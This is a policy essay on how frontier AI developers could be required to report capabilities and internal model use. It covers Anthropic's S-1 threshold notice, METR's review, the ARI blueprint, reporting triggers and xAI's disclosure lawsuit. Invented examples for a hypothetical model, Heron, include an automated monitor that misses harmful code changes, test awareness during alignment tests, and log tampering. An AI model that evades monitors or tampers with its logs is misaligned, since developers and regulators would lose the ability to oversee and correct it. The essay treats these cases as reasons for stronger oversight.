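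Some members of Congress would rather strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer argues that a legal basis would make the office harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST. It would also have CAISI license the independent auditors that frontier developers would have to use.

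Other lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Departments of Energy, State or War (the Pentagon), because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. In early May, the administration considered having the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Moving CAISI to the Pentagon would replace one conflict of interest with another, because the Pentagon wants powerful models for its own use.

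No agency has all the necessary knowledge, which is a reason to send disclosures to several. Executive Order 14409 accordingly divides the work among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and Kolt and colleagues also expected reports to reach more than one agency. British practice suggests that this can work. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but it tests models, contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Transformer, this gives it more influence across government than CAISI has.

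A company could write one report for several agencies if the first recipient had to pass each of the others the part it could use. Suppose Heron's developer sent its hacking results to CAISI on 12 April. CAISI could repeat the tests while the NSA judged whether other countries had similar models. CISA would also need access so that it could advise infrastructure owners, but the Treasury might need only a short warning for banks.

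This plan depends heavily on CAISI. If a political appointee told it to withhold the report, CISA might never know there was a report to ask for. Sending the report directly to two agencies would reduce that danger but slightly increase the risk of leaks. After what happened to CAISI in 2026, that tradeoff seems reasonable, at least for a short notice that leaves out technical details.

### Notice to Congress

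Notice to Congress would reach people whom the president cannot dismiss. In August, members of Congress asked why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, which they could ask only because they knew about earlier ones. Like Trahan and Protect Democracy in their complaints, they demanded oversight but did not propose a particular kind of notice. Oversight is difficult, however, if legislators do not know which models exist.

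The rules on covert action offer a precedent. The president must inform the congressional intelligence committees about covert operations but can, in exceptional cases, tell only eight senior members. Under a similar rule for AI, a few members of both parties could receive a brief account of each dangerous capability that developers report, along with the names of the agencies that know about it. Members would not need the model's weights or a description of how the company trained it.

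There are good objections to briefing members of Congress. More recipients mean more chances of a leak, and a member who learns something alarming in a secret briefing may be unable to tell voters. Congress is also slow. When lawmakers tried to raise CAISI's funding above $20 million, a procedural rule stopped them from formally introducing their amendments.

Members of Congress can help without passing a law. A committee that knew about Mythos Preview in April could have asked CISA whether it had the model and, on learning that it didn't, asked Cairncross's office why, weeks before the agency got access.

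## Anthropic's public notice that it had crossed a research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Members of Congress, foreign governments and competitors could all read the filing on the same day. The notice concerned the speed of research inside the company, which outsiders cannot observe by using a product, whereas OpenAI's announcements about Astra had concerned a model being prepared for release. Anthropic's notice is the closest thing so far to a public capability notification about purely internal work, although it contained little to help readers judge the claim.

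### Doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic wrote the threshold itself, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which the November notice concerned, depends on how fast the company's models are improving:

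- The models must improve as much in one year as they would in two years at the baseline pace. The baseline takes in both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

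The company can "observe or expect" the doubling. Allowing expectations makes sense for an early warning because benchmark results reflect research that staff finished months earlier, so a company that waited for a clear trend would make its safety decisions too late.

Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress differs from doubling its researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the gap may be very large. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose compute growth used to supply a third of progress and better methods two-thirds. To double the pace, methods would have to supply five-thirds of the old total, or 2.5 times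 as much as before. If the old split was half and half, they would have to supply three times as much.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so speeding up the researchers alone has a limited effect. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. After also allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. The company's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain, and each step depends on an assumption that could be wrong. But someone who read only that progress had "doubled" would probably imagine a much smaller change inside the company.

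### How the news reached a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company doing this to file a registration statement, or S-1, describing its business and the main risks to investors. The company amends the S-1 until the sale can go ahead, and investors can sue if the final version misstates or omits a material fact. Anthropic's filing devoted 90 pages to risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that these included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

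One risk was that AI could accelerate Anthropic's research faster than its staff noticed. The company's position on this risk changed twice in 15 days.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Original S-1 | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
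| 2 November | First amendment | This has happened before, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model and the amendment covers the company's whole research programme. Anthropic based its conclusion on its forecasts for future models and the general speed of its progress, not on what its existing models had shown. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

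Investor law had a clear advantage here because the risk of lawsuits gave Anthropic a reason to keep the paragraph accurate while the facts were changing. But nobody in government had confirmed the claim. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has passed judgement on the prospectus's accuracy. A developer that stays private does not have to file a prospectus, so the public might have heard nothing in November if Anthropic had postponed its share sale by a year. A much larger company could also decide that its AI laboratory's research pace is not material to its shareholders.

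### What Anthropic must do now

Meeting the threshold triggers a set of plans. Anthropic wants "eyes on everything", meaning it would record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. This goal responds to a danger Anthropic described in the S-1, that AI could take over so much of the work that people no longer understand or control parts of it.

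The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. It wants its own testers to find more jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Its risk reports are to describe progress on these plans, and outsiders are to review the reports.

None of these measures pauses research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and promised further reports, so readers could learn that it had crossed an important threshold but not what had changed as a result.

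### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the claim came from METR five days before the notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

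METR called this access unprecedented. It covered benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR was mostly examining data that Anthropic had produced.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were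 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Which explanation is right matters because 1.4 is well below Anthropic's threshold.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI, since progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, found an acceleration on three of four measures that seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's recent gains. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. On a rough calculation, progress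 without that assistance would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The index can also barely register a large gain in automating research. Anthropic's August risk report included results for an unreleased system called Model 2. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Yet it was only 1.5 points ahead on the general index, or about a month of progress, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work.

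### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, while METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to take out confidential material that might help rival developers move faster.

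That is a believable reason for hiding details of training methods, but the redactions also covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's notice depended on the last two subjects, AI's contribution and the company's expectations. The public can examine the evidence for past acceleration in some detail but must trust Anthropic and METR on the rest.

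METR's companion report shows that Anthropic's public notice was less informative than the private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

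In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The public statement in August may well have been true. A law against false statements would do little about the problem, which was that Anthropic rounded a number in the more reassuring direction.

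METR (2026) had already complained in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and questions had weaknesses, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully replacing researchers.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has reported on the same subject with different measures. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November it reported on the share of research tasks that its agents complete.

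A share of tasks is easier to picture than a change in the slope of an index, but it is easy to misread. It could rise because researchers had learned which tasks not to hand over, or fall because they had started handing over harder ones. Even if the share doubled, research would not necessarily go twice as fast, since people would still have to choose the tasks, check the results and redo the failures.

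Anthropic published a third kind of figure in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated, from its own models' ratings, that Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August. An official cannot tell which company is closer to automating its research by comparing a share of tasks completed, a share of work led and a pace of progress.

### The case for compulsory notices

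Public notices could have warned people who badly misjudged the pace of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Someone looking only at released models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. Governments that plan from public releases would probably make the same mistake.

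According to Mowshowitz, the companies had been warning for months that research was accelerating, but many experts changed their minds only after METR had looked at the data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September. If that is right, a notice without an outside check would give much less warning than its advocates hope.

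The accountability argument is stronger. Because Anthropic had published a threshold, METR could compare the August report with it, and Zinner could follow the company's position from one amendment to the next. Now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met, anyone can ask whether it has built the monitoring it planned, whereas a confidential notice would have left such questions to officials.

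A notice also gives people who disagree about policy some common facts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press story on METR's findings the same day. People on both sides of the slowdown debate can now argue about a doubling that an outsider has examined. Legislators can also request the full METR report now that they know it exists. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that Congress should see the full report.

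### Hype, rivals and self-written thresholds

A sceptic would point out that Anthropic announced its research breakthrough while preparing to sell shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week after the notice, describes a plan to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before expenses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic fails. To an investor who accepts that plan, a notice that research is accelerating is good news. Announcing an expectation also carries little risk, because nobody can disprove it yet.

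In this case, the charge of hype is weak. Anthropic issued no press release, and METR's main complaint was that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. But another company could easily behave differently, and loose productivity figures are already common. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic for reporting a staff survey without explaining the question or how long people had spent answering it. Large increases in code output are no more conclusive. One commenter, discussing an analysis by Kwa, suggested that easier code production might let a company test more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

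The danger of helping rivals depends on how much a notice reveals. Even a redacted notice reveals that the developer has crossed the threshold, which could push other developers to follow. But the developer can withhold its methods, which the law already protects as trade secrets. METR published its conclusions without such methods, which suggests that a developer can safely disclose a figure and a range. I expect one more notice to do little competitive harm now that both leading companies have advertised their progress.

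The hardest problem is that companies write their own thresholds. Anthropic chose the baseline, decides what counts as "plausible" and "likely", and can rewrite the policy. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed the threshold, while most of the researchers closest to the data leaned against a crossing in July. A law requiring companies to give notice whenever they met their own thresholds would reward those that set vague or very high ones, and a company with no threshold would never have to give notice.

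Legislators could define a common measure, but any single number will miss something, as the general index did with Model 2. A better rule would require each developer to report, on fixed dates, a broad index, a test of research ability, and its own judgement of what the results mean. An outside evaluator would see the full evidence and could publish any disagreement. The company would still have discretion, but unusual choices would be visible.

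### What a usable notice would contain

Anthropic's notice provides a starting point, because its gaps are easy to identify.

| What readers need to know | What Anthropic disclosed on 10 November |
|---|---|
| What the company has crossed | The threshold, which it defines in a separate policy |
| The size of the change | No figure |
| Whether the company measured or expects it | Expected, with no date and no model named |
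| How much of the change comes from AI | AI was already accelerating research; no share given |
| What the company will do differently | It was still evaluating the implications |
| When it will report again | Further reports to follow |

Redwood Research's advice on productivity claims would fill several of these gaps. Redwood recommends that a company define its terms precisely, give both its institutional view and the views of key individuals, and explain its reasons, even if it has to redact some of them. The notice should also arrive quickly, because a company that waits 60 days while progressing at double its old pace makes about as much progress as it used to make in four months.

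The developer of the hypothetical model Heron could meet these requirements in a single paragraph:

> On 3 June, we concluded that our models are improving at about 1.8 times their 2024–25 pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.5. This estimate includes Heron, an unreleased model that our staff have used since 8 March. We expect the pace to reach two to three times the 2024–25 level by December. We attribute more than half of the gain to AI assistance, because our training compute has grown no faster than before. An outside evaluator saw all our evidence, agrees with the current estimate and thinks our forecast is too low. From today, we will log every change Heron makes to our training code, and a second team will review the logs. We will update this notice by 1 September.

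The sentence reporting the evaluator's disagreement is the most useful one for a government because it shows where to ask for more detail. A rival would learn that Heron exists and roughly how fast its developer is moving, but nothing about how to build it.

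## Proposals for regular reports on internal models

Anthropic chose when to announce that its research had accelerated and how much to say. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that federal law set both the timing and the content of such disclosures. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would require the largest developers to tell the government every quarter how far they have automated their research, and to report any material change within four business days.

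The blueprint gives three reasons for treating automated research differently from other risks, such as biological weapons. Faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, perhaps before regulators have updated their standards. People also oversee less of the work as AI does more of it, so reporting will be harder to introduce later. And outsiders cannot tell whether AI that improves AI will cause runaway acceleration or stall, because companies hold the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

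The Institute for Progress, a think tank, described a similar gap in knowledge when responding to a July letter. In the letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination. The institute found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automating research, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI capabilities or what risks it would bring.

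### Which companies would report, and on what

The blueprint covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the revenue test in the state laws, the spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no product to sell. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities.

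The quarterly filing would describe a company's research as a whole, so it would avoid many arguments about whether a particular model is in "internal use". The developer of the hypothetical model Heron could not escape the duty to report by splitting Heron into variants or calling its first months an experiment.

The main measure would be the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each of four broad categories of research and development. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the hours human researchers would have needed for the same work, but only as a supplement, because auditors can check computing records much more easily.

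Suppose that research at Heron's developer uses 40 million chip-hours between April and June, and that 12 million go to experiments Heron designs and starts without human approval. The autonomous share is 30%. If it was 8% in the previous quarter, officials can see a large change without learning what the experiments were about. But regulators would have to define "autonomous" carefully. If a person approved each of Heron's experiments with one click, the company might count all 12 million hours as human-directed.

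The blueprint's test of meaningful oversight would catch some of this. Under the test, people must be able to step in, and actually do so, before the AI's work feeds into other research. They must also have time to assess each action properly, enough information to verify that the system is safe, and a review process that gives them real control. Companies would report what share of the AI's output a person had examined. If 40 reviewers had to check 120,000 of Heron's changes in 60 working days, each would have less than ten minutes per change, even if they did nothing else. An official could then reasonably doubt a claim of "100% human review".

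ARI borrowed the timetable from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires listed companies to file a quarterly report and a separate notice of important events in between. If Heron's developer discovered on Monday 3 May that the model had taken over most of the developer's experiments, it would have to tell the government by Friday 7 May. The blueprint lets regulators set the deadline for the quarterly report. If they copied the 40 days that the SEC gives large companies, the report for April to June could arrive as late as 9 August.

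The blueprint sets no figure for a "material" change, and it is inconsistent about when the four days begin. They run from the company's discovery of the change in the main text, but from the change itself in the summary table. Counting from discovery is more practical, since a company cannot report a change it does not know about, but it favours companies that make little effort to detect changes.

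The four-day notice is also limited to changes in research automation, so the company would not have had to file one when tests showed on 5 April that Heron could break into well-protected networks. Each developer would have to state in its published safety framework when it notifies federal authorities about such abilities. The deadline would therefore depend on how strict the federal standards for those frameworks were.

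DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI was calling for these disclosures in late October, while the new task force under the director of national intelligence was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

### Who would read and check the filings

The blueprint does not specify who would receive the filings. Congress could give the whole job to the Commerce Department or divide it among several agencies. The filings would be confidential, with trade secrets exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get an annual report that combines information from all the developers, and summaries in only one category, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. With only a handful of companies in the scheme, the combined figures could easily hide one that was far ahead of the rest.

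The comparison with the SEC is weakest on confidentiality, because listed companies publish their filings. Nobody outside government could check a confidential filing about Heron, so the public would have to rely on the government's examiners to find errors.

Brad Carson, the president of ARI, compares AI developers to banks and drug companies, which already work under federal rules. The blueprint's inspection method comes from banking. A standing team, like those the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks, would examine each developer's safety practices while other officials tested its models. Both are necessary because a test can show that a company has done nothing about a model that crossed a threshold, and an inspection can show that the company never ran the test.

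If a filing looked wrong, the regulator could examine the company's internal records or send an accredited private verifier to do so. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for correcting an honest mistake. They could never be penalized solely for a truthful disclosure.

Private verifiers would take on routine work only after the regulator had certified that there were enough of them. At first, the government would do all the examinations. Later, each developer would choose one verifier to work alongside the government, and eventually the government would assign the developer a second. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules deal well with the problem of auditors depending on the companies they audit. Hiring enough skilled officials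 for the first phase is harder, since CAISI is small and those people can earn much more at the companies.

Senior officials could also use what the government learned to halt a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the officials who forced Fable 5 offline in June would have had to defend Amazon's disputed finding before a judge within days to keep the model offline.

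### What a report on one model could contain

These filings would show how much research a company had automated, but reveal fairly little about any single model. Charnock and colleagues offer a better guide to individual models, with 15 questions in four categories.

*Capabilities* covers benchmark scores, how the model differs from public models, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to running it. The company would also say whether the model is a variant of a public one, since a variant would probably have had similar safety training. *Usage* covers the model's tasks, how long it works without human direction, and how much of its work on training new models gets expert review.

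*Safety mitigations* covers the safeguards, how the company has tried to break them, and the model's results on tests for misaligned behaviour. *Governance* covers forbidden uses, staff access, the rules for employees, how often the company updates its practices, and how it responds to worrying model behaviour.

Heron's developer might answer as follows on 30 June. All the figures are invented.

| Category | Sample report on Heron |
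|---|---|
| Capabilities | Heron is a new model, not a variant of a public one. It scores 71% on a software engineering test, against 58% for our best public model. Unlike our public models, it can break into well-protected networks without human help. It accounts for 64% of our internal model use. |
| Usage | Heron writes code, generates training data and runs experiments, usually for three to ten hours between human instructions. Experts review 35% of its changes to our training pipeline. An automated monitor checks the rest. |
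| Safety mitigations | We log all of Heron's actions. In a test with 40 deliberately harmful changes, the monitor missed six. Heron showed signs of knowing that it was being tested in 22% of our alignment tests. |
| Governance | Heron may not alter its own weights or use customer data unsupervised. About 900 staff have access. If it tampers with a log, we suspend it within an hour. We review these rules every month. |

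The answers are much more useful together. The monitor missed 15% of the harmful changes in the test, and it is the only check on 65% of real changes. If Heron began making harmful changes at random, and the experts caught every one they saw, about one in ten would still reach the next model. Readers couldn't work this out from a summary that said only "we use human review and automated monitoring."

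Charnock and colleagues accept that 15 questions may be too many at first and suggest starting with four:

- which worrying behaviours the company looks for, and how it would respond
- how the model's abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training pipeline an expert reviews, and how

This short list is good for finding out about Heron's hacking ability, but it leaves out how the company tested its safeguards. An official would learn that experts review 35% of the changes, but not that the monitor misses 15% of the harmful ones. The list should include a question about safeguard testing, at least in the confidential version.

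Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has been running, but left these questions out as lower priorities. Regulators who do not know which models exist need this information. Answering the questions should take little extra work, because a company would have to compile an inventory of its internal models before it could write the report.

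Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in a system card. A system card can explain how internal models helped build the product it accompanies, but it may omit research that has not yet led to a product. In either format, benchmark scores will be an imperfect guide, because the best models may already score close to full marks on the tests that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

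Reporting could also make companies behave worse. A company that must disclose weaknesses in its governance may avoid looking for them. It may also cite a rival's weaker safeguards as proof that its own are good enough. The promise not to punish truthful disclosure would make companies less reluctant to look for weaknesses, but it would not protect a company's reputation if the report became public.

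### What the federal proposals would require before release

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in early June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint's central requirement is that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. A model that the company kept internal would never undergo this evaluation.

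Another part of OpenAI's plan does cover internal models. Outside organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess "highly capable internal deployments", security, internal monitoring, and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. CAISI would receive the findings, which would give officials much better evidence than the quarterly summaries companies write under state law. However, there are very few qualified assessors and no agreed way to measure the progress they would assess. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently.

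OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents covers those "involving deployed models". The break-in at Hugging Face a month later, in July, happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. On an ordinary reading, the proposal would not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

Anthropic published a tougher plan about a week after OpenAI published its own. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests. The plan's effect on Heron would depend on what counts as deployment. ARI avoids this problem by defining deployment to include internal use. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* also relied on the term, requiring a company to have a plan for assessing catastrophic risks before deployment.

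In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and obtain a third-party audit, and would protect whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The whistleblower protection could matter most for a model that only employees have seen. The draft would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. If that included the state rules on internal use, officials could know less about unreleased models than they do now, unless the federal disclosures provided the same information. OpenAI's plan carries a similar risk. Khan warns that Congress could override state laws years before the federal evaluations meant to replace them are ready.

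A House bill introduced on 25 June comes closer to what officials would have needed in April. It would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A bill from March, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide what developers must tell it and what they must tell the public. That division is sensible, but the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) gives as examples training data, training methods and user data collection, which would reveal little about Heron's hacking.

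Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, by September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Ten days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that another measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Between the two reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause sent the Senate a letter asking for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". They also wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress.

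### What should start the duty to report

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that release is a bad trigger for reports, though a convenient one because companies already test models and write system cards at that point. Developers are in a great hurry to launch, so if a report could delay a launch, they will finish it on time whatever its quality, and safety researchers will waste effort in the rush. Tying reports to release also implies that the danger begins then, although Greenblatt thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use. A model that the company keeps for itself would never trigger a report.

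Greenblatt also sees problems with starting the duty just before internal use. Companies could rush even more, because the report would hold up their own research. The rules would become complicated as companies found new ways to train and use models, and companies would strongly resist announcing models they had not released.

Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports. They would cover an unreleased model if it was considerably more capable than the public ones and staff had used it for longer than a set period. Companies could wait a few months before publishing to avoid revealing their launch plans.

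The table applies each trigger to Heron, whose staff start using it on 8 March.

| Trigger | When the report is due | What it can tell officials about Heron | How the company could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 September | Complete test results, perhaps written up in a hurry | Keep Heron internal |
| Internal use | 8 March | Early results, but not the hacking ability | Call the first months an experiment |
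| Capability threshold, with four business days to report | 9 April | The hacking ability and the first safeguards | Delay the tests or set a high threshold |
| Fixed calendar | 31 March and 30 June | In March, that staff are using Heron; in June, the hacking ability and almost four months of experience | Write vaguely |

A fixed reporting date is the hardest trigger to manipulate, since the company cannot move it. It also produces the most informative report, because by June the company knows how Heron behaves in daily work and how often the monitor fails. But officials would lose most of the spring, which they could have spent preparing power companies and hospitals.

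The threshold gives much earlier warning. Greenblatt doubts that companies' thresholds are precise enough to rely on, and finds it hard to say in advance what they should be. This objection is strong for research automation, where Anthropic and METR could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but weaker for hacking, where testers can at least agree on whether a model broke into a test network.

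Charnock and colleagues propose that a company report after any significant change in how it uses its internal models, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Heron's arrival on 8 March would count as a significant change. The April test might not, if staff kept using the model as before. The next report would then be due on 6 June, two months after the discovery.

They also discuss a better definition of a significant change, which comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide to risk reporting. A company would update its report whenever something undermined its published argument that the internal use was safe. If the March argument had assumed that Heron could not break out of a secure network, the April result would require a new report immediately. The company would find it hard to call the result insignificant, because it would have published the assumption a month earlier.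 The length of a report could depend on how much had changed, so most quarterly reports would be short.

Reports on a fixed schedule work only while models change slowly enough that officials can learn something about the next model from a report on the current one. Greenblatt accepts this and wants safeguards strong enough for any model the company might plausibly have within about six months. If AI made research much faster, no company could maintain that margin, and reports would have to come more often. ARI's proposed four-day notice would help by warning officials of the change that makes quarterly reports too slow.

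Extending that notice to dangerous abilities would fill the gap in Heron's case. Officials would receive a short report on 31 March, a notice of the hacking ability by 9 April and a full account on 30 June. The April notice could be a single page, which even a company in a hurry could write properly.

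## Trade-secret and security objections, and xAI's lawsuit over disclosure

A developer that has to report on its internal models may object that the report would reveal trade secrets or attract spies. In the United States, it can also argue that the duty to report is unconstitutional. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, is making that argument against AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data.

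AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose what a model can do, and it applies only to systems the public can use, so it would not cover the hypothetical model Heron until release. The case still matters for capability reports because the courts have to decide how much a state can make an AI company reveal.

### What AB 2013 requires

Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for any generative AI system released to Californians since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 topics a summary must cover. They include the sources and size of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether and why the developer cleaned or otherwise modified them.

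xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief disclosure the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI's disclosure is also broad. It groups the company's data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A rival could copy very little from that, but the public cannot learn much from it either. xAI fears that California will demand more. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers complained that the company could not tell whether a summary should be 100 words long or 100 pages.

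### The trade-secret claim

Under California law, information is a trade secret if its owner has tried to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. The federal test is similar. The information does not have to be an invention, and a new combination of public facts can qualify, but publishing the information permanently ends the protection.

xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. One of its examples concerns legal AI. Many developers would collect rulings from the courts' own websites, but one that found a less obvious source could train a better model. A rival that learned of the source could then collect the same documents. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, so xAI argues that California cannot make it publish such secrets without compensation.

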